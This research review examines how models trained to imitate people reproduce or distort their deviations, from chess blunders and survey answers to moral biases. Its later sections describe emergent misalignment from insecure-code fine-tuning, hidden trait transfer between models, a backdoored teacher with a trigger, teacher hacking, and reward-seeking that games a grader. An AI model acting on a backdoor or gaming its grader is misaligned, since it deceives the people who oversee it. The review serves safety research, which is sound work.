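At T = 0.5, the formula makes the most common option more likely, whether or not it is proper, so the setting that reduced four individual deviations can also amplify a shared one. If 60% of workers skip the receipt and the rest are split evenly among four other ways of handling the claim, the model skips the receipt 90% of the time.

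This can happen even when only a minority of workers deviate. Suppose 40% of workers paste in the same stock reply, while the other 60% are split evenly among six different proper answers. At T = 0.5, the model would give the stock reply 73% of the time, and near T = 0 it would give it almost every time. Language models generate text one piece at a time, so real figures would differ, but the danger is plausible wherever lazy answers vary much less than careful ones. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved language models' scores on questions about Wikipedia passages, but those questions have short answers that careful readers would mostly agree on.

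### What a crowd knows

Majority choice is only one way for a model to surpass its teachers. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three:

- **Skill denoising:** people make different errors, and the model gives the most common answer.
- **Skill selection:** different people know different subjects, and the model learns each subject mainly from those who know it.
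- **Skill generalization:** the model combines facts from several people to answer a question that none of them could answer.

They tested all three with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. In the denoising test, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy was close to a single expert's.

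Denoising fails when most people share a misconception. Selection can still work if people who know the subject write about it more than those who don't. With enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. For expense claims, most of the records on difficult receipts would need to come from workers who open them. Paying by the claim could have the opposite effect, since workers who skip receipts finish more claims.

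Generalization was harder. The test questions required two facts that no single expert knew together, such as who founded a company and where that person was born. A simple guessing rule got 20% right, while the model got 34%, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. This matters for deviations too, because a model that can combine what different people know may also be able to combine their shortcuts into one that nobody used, though Abreu and colleagues did not test that.

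### Models built to make mistakes

The developers of the Maia models want them to make human mistakes, so that players can practise against a realistic opponent and learn which of their own errors are typical. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes nine models, each trained on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Each model was most accurate on players near its own training level, where it matched the human's actual move in about 51% to 53% of positions. Versions of Stockfish weakened by limiting how far ahead they search matched at most 41%.

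Weak players' blunders are partly predictable, so their play is not just good play with random mistakes mixed in. CSSLab (2020), the research group behind Maia, reported that even when a player made a terrible mistake, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicted that exact move more than 25% of the time. Players of similar strength therefore make many of the same errors. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a network to recognise positions in which more than 10% of players blunder. It was right 76.9% of the time on a test where half the positions were of this kind.

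Even Maia leaves out some of the mistakes in its training games. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues explain in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each version plays above the level of those games because it chooses the average move for that level. They compare the weakest version to "a committee of 1100-rated players" whose individual mistakes tend to cancel out. That version's Lichess profile has shown ratings of 1432 in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes per game, and 1582 in the slowest games. It still blunders, mostly where 1100-rated players tend to make the same mistake.

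The second version, *Maia-2* (2024), replaced the nine models with one that adjusts to both players' ratings. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which also takes the previous seven positions as input. On the same set of blitz positions, the original Maia matched 51.6% of human moves, Maia-2 52.0% and Maia-3 57.1%. According to the project's website, Maia Chess, the current model can target any rating from 600 to 2600.

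These scores don't measure how faithfully a model copies the frequency of mistakes. In the example with the 60% option, a model that always chooses that option matches a randomly chosen worker 60% of the time. A model that copies the mix exactly matches him only 40% of the time, because

0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40.

A score for matching single choices therefore favours the model that has lost every deviation. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) also found that move accuracy is a limited measure for models meant to reproduce a player's style. A better test for deviations is to let the model act many times and compare how often it and people make each kind of error.

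Allie, an alternative to Maia, comes closer to such a test. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) reports thousands of games it played against people on Lichess. Its basic version samples moves at temperature 1. With an added search that looked further ahead in positions where a person would think longer, its strength differed from its opponents' by only 49 rating points on average. Players of equal strength can still make different mistakes.

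### The clock

Even at T = 1, a model can match the mix of human choices overall but get it wrong in particular situations, when the humans knew something that isn't in the model's input. For example, chess players blunder more when they are short of time, but the Maia models don't take the clock as input, and their developers leave out moves made after a player has dropped below 30 seconds.

Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two nearly identical models on games that included time trouble, but gave only one of them clock information. When players had less than 5% of their starting time left, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. The model with clock information blundered on 11.4%, and the model without it on 9.5%. When players had plenty of time, the model without clock information played worse than they did. It had learned an average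 of relaxed and hurried play.

The researchers then gave the first model a false clock that showed plenty of time in the same positions. Its blunder rate fell to 9.0%, which shows that it was responding to the clock and not just to the kind of position that arises late in a game. Over all positions, the two models' accuracy in predicting moves differed by only 0.73 percentage points, so the problem was hard to detect from overall accuracy.

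An expense log that leaves out deadlines could have the same effect. Suppose a worker skips receipts only on the last day of the month. A model that isn't given the date would skip some receipts all month, but fewer than the worker does on the last day. A more flexible model would help in Jiang and colleagues' example of one bad day in a hundred, but no model can learn deadlines from a log that omits them.

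### Copying one player

HCH consists of copies of one person, so a model of a single player is a closer comparison than a model of everyone at that player's level. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a general Maia model separately on the games of each of 400 players. The personal models predicted their players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best general Maia, with improvements on good moves, small errors and serious blunders.

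The researchers then took 100 games by one of the 400 players and checked which personal model predicted the moves best. This identified the player 98.3% of the time, and 98.9% of the time when they used only the blunders. A player's mistakes are at least as distinctive as the rest of his play, and a model trained on his games reproduces them.

This method needed a lot of data. With 5,000 games, a personal model was slightly better than the general one, but with 1,000 games it was worse. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) reduced the requirement to 20 games. Their model starts from a well-documented player who resembles the new one, then adjusts to the new player's games. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. For someone with few records, such a model may fill the gaps with the habits of the person it started from, which could include deviations the new person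 never made.

### One Hugh or many workers

Suppose that instead of H, a hundred people from all over the city compare the two transit designs in Christiano and colleagues' example, and each favours a nearby stop. These preferences differ from person to person, so a model that gives the most common recommendation probably won't reproduce them. But if all hundred drive to work and care little about buses, the model will keep that bias and may show it more consistently than they did.

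If the engineers train the model only on Hugh, nobody else's preferences offset his. When a question involves his neighbourhood, the recommendation that suits him may be the most common one in the records. Lowering the temperature would then make the model favour his stop more reliably than Hugh does, because he sometimes feels guilty and recommends the other design.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a low temperature also improves on a single expert who usually chooses correctly but sometimes picks at random. Hugh's rare lapses, such as the one bad day in a million that Christiano mentions, would disappear in the same way. A settled motive differs from this random noise because it pushes Hugh's answers in the same direction each time.

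Using many workers instead of Hugh has its own drawbacks. The most common answer among a hundred people may not be what any of them would conclude with HCH's help. Averaging also removes unusual answers that somebody might want to keep. If one annotator in ten refuses to recommend a dangerous fast, a model that always gives the most common answer will never refuse.

The averaging may also stop if the model can identify whose work it is continuing. If even BERT could recognise a productive annotator's questions, a model given several pages by one worker might predict what that worker would write next, including his shortcuts. Engineers who want the average would have to remove such clues from the model's input, or prompt it without any one person's earlier work.

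## Language models standing in for survey respondents

Researchers have used surveys, economic games and moral dilemmas to test how well models imitate particular people. People's responses to these show what they value and what they will do for money, so they reveal more about motives than chess moves do. In most of the tests, the researchers describe a person to an ordinary chatbot and tell it to answer as that person would, rather than training a model on the person's records.

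### Interviews with a thousand people

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 Americans who roughly matched the population in age, race, education and politics. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for two hours about their life and opinions. They then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, took a personality test and played games for real money. The researchers put each interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate the participant.

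People don't always answer a question the same way twice, so participants took the survey again two weeks later. They repeated their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time, while the model matched those answers 68.85% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the second figure by the first:

68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85.

The 85% figure is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which participants matched their own answers when asked again. The model matched about seven in ten answers, while participants matched about eight in ten of their own. Random guessing would have matched 27%. A model that knew only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology matched roughly 58%, or 0.71 on the scaled measure, so the interview added about 11 percentage points.

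In a 2026 revision, the researchers repeated the analysis with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. With the interview alone, it matched 69.4% of answers, about the same as before. Adding the participant's answers to other survey questions raised this by about three points. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one question in ten and grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

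In the revision, the researchers also checked whether the model was imitating the individual or just giving its usual answers. Given only basic demographic facts, the model matched the participant's answers 61% of the time and those of a version with no information about anyone 75% of the time. Given the interview and survey answers, it matched the participant 73% of the time and the uninformed version 64%. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

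### Digital twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got weaker results on questions that were less like the information the model had. They started with people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences, and made a "digital twin" of each person by putting all of that person's answers into GPT-4.1's prompt. Then 1,784 of these people took part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as privacy, fairness and hiring algorithms, and their twins answered the same questions.

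| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here measures how close each twin's answers were to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that is one point off scores 0.833. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also did, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The 500 answers improved the correlation somewhat but hardly improved accuracy.

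The twins' answers also varied less than the people's, with a smaller standard deviation for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to the uninformed model's than to those of the person it imitated.

Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the earlier answers, but the highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, at temperature 0. Some of the difficulty lies in the questions, since even a conventional statistical model trained on up to 650 other participants' answers to the same question stayed below 0.29. Much of what made people answer differently from one another was apparently not in their 500 earlier answers.

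The results differ from those of the interview study partly because the two teams measured different things. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues calculated correlations across questions for each participant. A model can do well on that measure by knowing which statements most people agree with. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across participants for each question, which shows whether the model can tell one person from another.

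### The right average and the wrong people

Survey clients often need only group results, which models can predict quite well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a system that uses no interviews or individual training records to estimate how groups answer surveys. The system got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 82.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. In opinion surveys, about 6% of its predicted answers would have to move to other options to match the actual distributions.

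AI estimates can be much less accurate on unfamiliar subjects. Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in human respondents, tested several methods. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, says that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate how much people disagree.

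Even a perfect average would not show that a model deviates when a particular person would. Suppose 10 of 100 workers skip the receipts on their expense claims, and a model has to predict which ones. If it names ten workers at random, its average is exactly right, but on average only one of the ten is a real skipper. With a correlation of 0.2 between prediction and behaviour, about the level of the digital twins, the expected number of real skippers among the ten is

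100 × (0.1² + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 2.8.

| Prediction | Share of skippers predicted | Real skippers found | Workers classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody skips | 0% | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| Ten workers at random | 10% | 1 of 10 | 82% |
| Ten workers, correlation 0.2 | 10% | 2.8 of 10 | 85.6% |
| The right ten workers | 10% | 10 of 10 | 100% |

As in chess, accuracy favours a model that has lost every deviation, even over the two imperfect models with the right average.

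The group average is even less informative about an imitation of Hugh. The engineers want to know in which situations he would abandon a question or favour the transit stop near his house, and none of the studies here follows one person through enough repeated decisions to test that.

### Keeping the money

The games in the interview study come closest to testing self-interest, because participants could keep what they won. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another. Park and colleagues put all choices on a scale from 0 to 1. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed by 0.21 on average. The models' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29, compared with 0.28 for predicting that everyone would make the average choice.

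Models given the interviews and survey answers followed individual differences in the games less closely (correlations of 0.45 to 0.50) than models given only demographic facts or a short self-description (0.56 and 0.57). Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values translate into behaviour when money is at stake. Hugh's interviewer may similarly learn that he considers himself fair without learning much about what he does when nobody checks.

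The simulated players also leaned more towards the option that would earn them the most. In hypothetical dilemmas, however, chatbots have shown less self-interest than people. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared a representative sample of 285 Americans with four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1. Nine of its 22 dilemmas set a person's own interests against those of others, such as whether to leave a job that you hate but that helps many people.

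According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing, such as staying in a job.

The results may be opposite because a chatbot treats a dilemma as a request for good moral advice, and a familiar economic game as a problem whose correct answer is the one that earns the most money. The studies don't test this explanation. Even so, engineers could not assume that a chatbot imitating Hugh is always less selfish than he is, or that it is always more selfish.

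Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers correlated less with their humans' answers on questions where one answer makes a person look better, and the twins' answers seemed to skew towards that one. Their answers also indicated less use of Netflix and TikTok than their humans reported. People often prefer not to admit their lapses, so these may be among the hardest tendencies for such a model to reproduce.

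### Doing nothing and saying no

The other 13 dilemmas were moral ones, such as whether to report unethical practices at work. Here the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. This preference, which psychologists call omission bias, is common in people, who tend to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act.

A model's "no" might reflect a preference for the outcome, so researchers ask about the same outcome in two ways. In an example from *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend is waiting for permission to put it down. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver stops him. Someone who thinks the deer should die says yes in the first version and no in the second. Someone who says no both times lets the deer suffer in the first and die in the second,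 so their answers consistently favor inaction but not either outcome.

Cheung and colleagues tested rewordings of this kind on 474 more people, then used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that both biases persisted in the models, while people's answers stayed relatively stable. The second bias was a tendency to say "no" whatever the question meant. 404 Media reports that rewording a question so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings produced an average gap of 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the models.

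If an employee would report his employer but a chatbot imitating him would keep quiet, the chatbot has amplified a human bias toward inaction but reduced a deviation made for moral reasons. Whether this bias makes an imitated Hugh more obedient depends on what happens by default. If he normally sends each answer on, doing nothing might mean sending an answer the real Hugh would have held back.

Newer models still show omission bias, but the degree varies widely. Lee and colleagues tested 13 models on 218 difficult dilemmas. The share of dilemmas in which a model chose inaction in both versions ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 55% for a small version of Gemma 3, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18%. In each of the three families where they compared two sizes, the larger model chose inaction in both versions less often. They did not test people, so we cannot tell from their figures which models exceed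 the human rate.

They also found that asking eight of the models to reason step by step cut the average rate from 30% to 14%. But the models then chose to intervene in both versions 14% of the time, up from 6%, so some of them had replaced one inconsistency with another.

The yes–no bias may have little to do with morality. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten recent models on 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, varying the wording, the order of the options and their labels. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias towards "no" of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. The word "no" itself accounted for 0.70 and the order of the options for the other 0.21. When the options had neutral labels such as A and B, the model showed no clear preference for rejecting the proposal.

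Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had almost no bias in the usual test but a strong preference for approving the proposal regardless of the labels. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) had already found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgements. Huang got more consistent results by letting the models write their decisions freely and having a second model classify them. Restricting an AI's replies to yes or no, as Collman suggested, would leave less room to change the subject but could therefore make this bias worse.

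### Imitating people and pleasing them

Companies train a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Later training rewards it for being helpful, harmless and pleasant to use. Most of the models in these studies went through both stages, so their errors could come from either.

Cheung and colleagues separated the effects of the training stages by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan reports that the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while two other versions did not: one with only pretraining, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. This suggests that the biases were produced or strengthened by chatbot training rather than by learning to predict people. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, and a pretrained model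 that answers almost at random would also show little bias.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained a language model on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. This training makes the model, also called Centaur, closer to the imitators in iterated amplification than a chatbot with a description of a person in its prompt. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside the training data better than existing psychological models did. It could also predict choices in modified tasks, including one that replaced the spaceships in a familiar experiment with magic carpets, and one that offered three options where similar training tasks had offered two.

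Critics doubt that these successes show Centaur thinks like a person. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, even data that people did not produce. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that comparing outputs alone can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that does not.

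This matters less to engineers who only need the right outputs and can check them against a person's answers than it does when no human answer is available, because a different process may then give a different answer. Centaur also did worse than GPT-4.1 as the basis for digital twins, although Peng and colleagues note that this may be because Centaur is built on an older Llama model or because of how they presented the questions.

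Training directly on the participants' answers helped in the revised interview study. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, and compared it with Claude Opus 5.5 on eight measures of distortion, such as reduced variety. Claude, given the interview and survey answers, closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between real people and a model given only demographic facts. The fine-tuned model closed 69%.

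In the games, though, the fine-tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer, and it contributed too much to others instead of too little. Its average error was 0.24, still lower than any prompted model's. Training on human records made its predictions more accurate but removed most of the differences between generous and selfish players.

### Copied, dampened, amplified and invented tendencies

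The table sorts the clearest results. "Facts only" means Claude Opus 5.5 given basic demographic facts, and "full record" means the same model given the interview and survey answers.

| Tendency | People | Models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the expected effect in an experiment (Park and colleagues) | Four of five experiments | The same four with the full record | Copied |
| Variety of survey answers (Park and colleagues) | 1 (reference) | 0.70 with facts only, 0.87 with the full record | Dampened |
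| Choosing self-interest when altruism means changing nothing (404 Media) | About half the time | Less than 1% | Dampened |
| Correlation between ideology and other attitudes (Park and colleagues) | 0.26 | 0.57 with facts only, 0.38 with the full record | Amplified |
| Size of experimental effects (Park and colleagues) | 1 (reference) | 8.2 with facts only, 4.9 with the full record | Amplified |
| Gap when "yes" and "no" swap meanings (404 Media) | 4.6 points | 9.8 to 33.7 points | Amplified |
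| Effect in the fifth experiment (Park and colleagues) | None detected | A clear effect with facts only | Invented |

One behaviour can fall under two headings. In four experiments, the models copied the direction of the effects but made them several times too large. In the fifth, on people's willingness to harm someone they see as less than human, a model with only the survey answers showed a significant effect in the opposite direction from the model with demographic facts. Cheung and colleagues regard the yes–no bias as new in the models, but people also showed a gap of 4.6 points, so it is an amplified tendency by the definition used here.

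A familiar experiment can also make a model look more human than it is. People tend to keep the option they get if they do nothing, which psychologists call the default effect. Peng and colleagues found a strong default effect in the twins with a classic experiment, but none with a new one. The classic result was probably in the model's training data. A model could therefore show a well-known human weakness when a question resembles a published study, but not in ordinary work.

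## Models trained on flawed work, another model's output or a grader's approval

A log of expense claims shows how often a worker skipped the receipt, but not how he treats customers or whether he would lie to his employer. A model trained on the log may still have to deal with customers or have a chance to lie to an employer. Several experiments since 2025 have found that training a model on one narrow kind of material can change its behaviour on subjects the material doesn't cover.

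### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with computer code. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, they took models already trained to be helpful and harmless and fine-tuned them on code containing security vulnerabilities, written in answer to programming requests. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful replies to general questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised in programming.

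Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so training on code is not enough to cause the effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, such as for a security class, did not change either. Their training answers were just as insecure, but the request gave an innocent reason for the flaws.

One explanation is that the model infers what kind of author would write such answers. In pretraining, models learn to predict text by many kinds of people, and working out who is writing a text makes the rest of it easier to predict. A programmer who leaves a security hole in a stranger's program without mentioning it is probably careless or malicious, unless a teacher asked for insecure code for a class.

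Some made-up numbers show how quickly such an inference could work. Say the model initially considers a helpful author 1,000 times as likely as a malicious one. Helpful authors leave an unmentioned flaw in 1% of their programs, and malicious ones in 50%. Each flawed program then makes malice 50 times more likely relative to helpfulness, and after two of them the odds of malice are

(1/1,000) × 50 × 50 = 2.5.

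If the user asked for flawed code, both authors would supply it nearly every time, so the code would hardly change the odds of which author wrote it. Fine-tuning rewards the model for better predictions, and a better guess about the author improves them, though fine-tuning does not calculate these odds explicitly.

The calculation leaves out a tired programmer who is paid by the task. He explains flawed code at least as well as a malicious programmer does, and he is much more common among paid workers. If the model infers malice anyway, it attributes to the worker a motive he did not have.

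Research on models' internal activity gives this explanation some support. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who worked on the insecure-code experiments, describes persona vectors. Researchers find one by comparing a model's activity on examples that show a trait, such as malice or sycophancy, with its activity on examples that don't. They can then use the difference to measure the trait, strengthen it or weaken it. If a model has a general vector for malice, training on malicious-looking code could shift its activity toward malice on every subject. But such a vector could exist even if insecure code has its effect in some other way.

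The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests another view, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. A simple version of this view does not easily explain the class comparison, because the same flawed code should do the same damage whatever the user's reason for wanting it. Erosion also would not explain why good behaviour can spread. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on a small number of conversations that tested traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, and found evidence that this kind of training can improve a model's behaviour more broadly.

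In these experiments the models copied the insecure code. If the people who wrote the code were only careless, the hostility on other subjects is a deviation the models introduced. But the training data did not include those people's answers to general questions, so there is no human rate of hostility to compare with the models' rate.

### Telling the model why

The class comparison suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting. Engineers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, then leave it out when they use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tried this on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When used without the instruction, the trained models very rarely showed the broader misbehaviour.

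Wichers and colleagues sketch a mathematical explanation in a second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), in which training changes a model only as far as its behaviour differs from what the training rewards. For example, a model might put flaws in 2% of its programs, while 90% of the training programs have them. Without an instruction, training has to close a gap of 88 percentage points. If an instruction already raises the model's rate to 90%, training has no gap to close, and the rate should return to 2% when the instruction is removed. If the instruction raises the rate only to 30%, training has to add the other 60 points, and some of that increase will probably remain after the instruction is removed.

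If this is right, instructions that bring out the trait more strongly before training should protect better, and Wichers and colleagues found that they do. Engineers can therefore compare many instructions with little effort before training. They also have to check that the instruction doesn't bring out the skill they want to teach, or the model will fail to learn that too.

A strong enough instruction can be hard to find. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the instructions often produced neither bad advice nor broader misbehaviour, possibly because the original model refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings of one instruction, and the best was "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor." They propose replacing the instruction with an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model.

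Inoculated models still learn the trait. In *Inoculation Prompting*, the instruction "You are evil" easily brought it out again. "You write insecure code" also did so to some degree, and even "You write secure code" had an effect. The method reduces the trait in ordinary use, but prompts that resemble the training can still bring it out.

This is a problem for a tree of models, because a node may receive a question about programming, and prompts about code brought the trait back. If the node's answer is then used to train the next model without the inoculating instruction, the trait could be passed on. The engineers would have to find such answers and inoculate again in every round.

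With human workers, whoever writes the training instructions would also have to know the reason for each flaw. For the expense log, the instruction might be "You are short of time and skip some receipts". If the worker actually skipped them because he thought the rule was pointless, the model would learn from a false explanation. The class comparison shows that giving an innocent reason can help, but it doesn't show what happens when the reason is wrong.

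### Numbers from a model that likes cats

An expert can find the flaws in insecure code by reading it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also pick up a trait from data in which no reader would notice it, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their design:

1. The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example with the prompt "You are obsessed with cats".
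2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
3. The researchers filter the results, so that the data contain no explicit mention of the trait.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers and ask it about other things.

The student sometimes acquires the trait. When asked about its favourite animal, it may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and showed it in a small Qwen model. Other researchers found it in a small version of Gemma 3.

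The teacher and the student need to start from the same model. A short calculation shows why. Let both start with the same weights, and let the teacher's trait come from a small change Δ to those weights. J is a matrix that gives the effect of small changes in the weights on the model's outputs for number sequences, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If training reduces the squared difference, its first small step changes the student's weights by

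ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, take the product of the two changes:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|².

The result cannot be negative, so if the student's weights move at all, they move in the teacher's direction, even though the training covers only numbers. The same weights also produce the answers about animals. The guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

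The calculation covers one small step and does not show that a liking for cats will appear. It also applies less directly when the trait comes from a prompt. The student then has the teacher's weights but not its prompt, and can match the numbers only by changing its weights to reproduce the prompt's effect.

Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Its experiments used open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which also makes the explanation harder to check for GPT-4o. If this explanation is right, engineers who train all the weights may have much less to worry about. But Qureshi reports similar effects in tiny neural networks, so LoRA may not account for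 every case.

Harmful behaviour can also pass from teacher to student in a way that is easier to explain. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with a backdoored teacher, which behaves harmfully only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. A clean student learned the same harmful response to the trigger but became better at refusing harmful requests without it, so an ordinary safety test would have suggested that the training had made the student safer. The attackers had corrupted the teacher and put the trigger in the prompts, so the experiment does not show that such behaviour arises by itself.

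In both cases the student copies its teacher, though in subliminal learning it does so only some of the time. The student may still differ from the human workers. If the first model in a series developed a preference for one supplier of car parts, every later model could copy it, even though nobody who produced the original records had that preference.

The loop of amplification and distillation seems exposed to this, because engineers might naturally build each new model from the last one or from a common ancestor. They could start some rounds from an unrelated model, but they would lose whatever useful training the old one had. Removing suspicious answers may not be enough. Qureshi warns that unwanted traits could survive in subtler patterns, stay hidden until something triggers them, or appear in one student but not another. Copies that share such a trait would also agree with one another,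 so a vote among them would not remove it.

### Students that exploit their teacher's mistakes

*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) starts from the finding that student models trained to match a teacher model's probabilities can differ considerably from the teacher and still outperform it. This is encouraging if the student loses the teacher's mistakes, as the chess models lost some of their players' blunders. But a student can also become more like its teacher and less like the person the teacher was meant to imitate.

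Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, call this teacher hacking. To detect it, they needed to know the right behaviour exactly, so they replaced the human expert with a three-billion-parameter language model, the "oracle". They first trained a teacher and a smaller student on a limited number of the oracle's answers, such as its answers to 25,000 requests for summaries. They then trained the student on the teacher's answers to 200,000 more requests, measuring the student's distance from both the teacher and the oracle during training. The distance between two models is zero when they give every answer the same probability, and grows as their probabilities diverge.

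When the student was trained for 50 passes on a fixed set of the teacher's answers, it kept getting closer to the teacher, but it got closer to the oracle only at first and then moved away. The student was also getting closer to the teacher on new requests, so this was different from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Engineers who compared the student only with the teacher would have seen steady progress.

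Teacher hacking did not appear when the teacher or the student wrote new answers for every training pass. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute this to more varied data, and also recommend two measures that take less computation: a wider range of requests and a larger fixed set of answers. Early in training, the student's distance from the teacher shrinks along a regular mathematical curve. Teacher hacking begins around the point where the distance departs from that curve, which provides a warning sign that doesn't require an oracle.

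The three models correspond closely to the system that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei built, with H as the oracle, H′ as the teacher and X as the student. If H′ wrongly predicts that H ignores labour costs, X can get better at predicting H′ by ignoring them more consistently. The engineers can measure the distance from X to H′ whenever they like, but they have to ask H to measure the distance from X to H.

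Small differences can also add up over several rounds without any hacking. Suppose the frequency of each behaviour changes by at most one percentage point from teacher to student. If a worker skips 10% of receipts, the first model skips between 9% and 11%, and the tenth could skip anywhere from 0% to 20%, although every student passed its comparison with its own teacher. New records from H in each round would limit this drift.

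Tiapkin and colleagues used models that are very small by current standards and trained only one generation of students. They measured total distance rather than particular errors, so their results do not show whether the student copied the teacher's mistakes at the same rate or amplified them. The mistakes also do not have to involve a motive.

### Why a grader can add a new aim

Distillation can use reinforcement learning instead of imitation, as in max-HCHᴬ and Zhu's account of training an assistant. The grader that scores the answers may be a person, another model or a set of automatic tests.

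Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning doesn't penalise a model for departing from what the worker would have done, so the model may find ways to score well that no worker used. One way that works on almost any task is to figure out what the grader wants and provide it.

People do this too. The MTurk worker who wrote 50 characters more than the minimum was guessing what a client would accept, but he wanted the client's approval for the money. A model that learns to act on its beliefs about the grader has acquired a version of this habit without the financial motive.

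*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can score highly without being reward-seeking. For example, it may open every receipt out of habit, whereas a reward-seeking model would stop if it came to believe that the grader no longer checked them.

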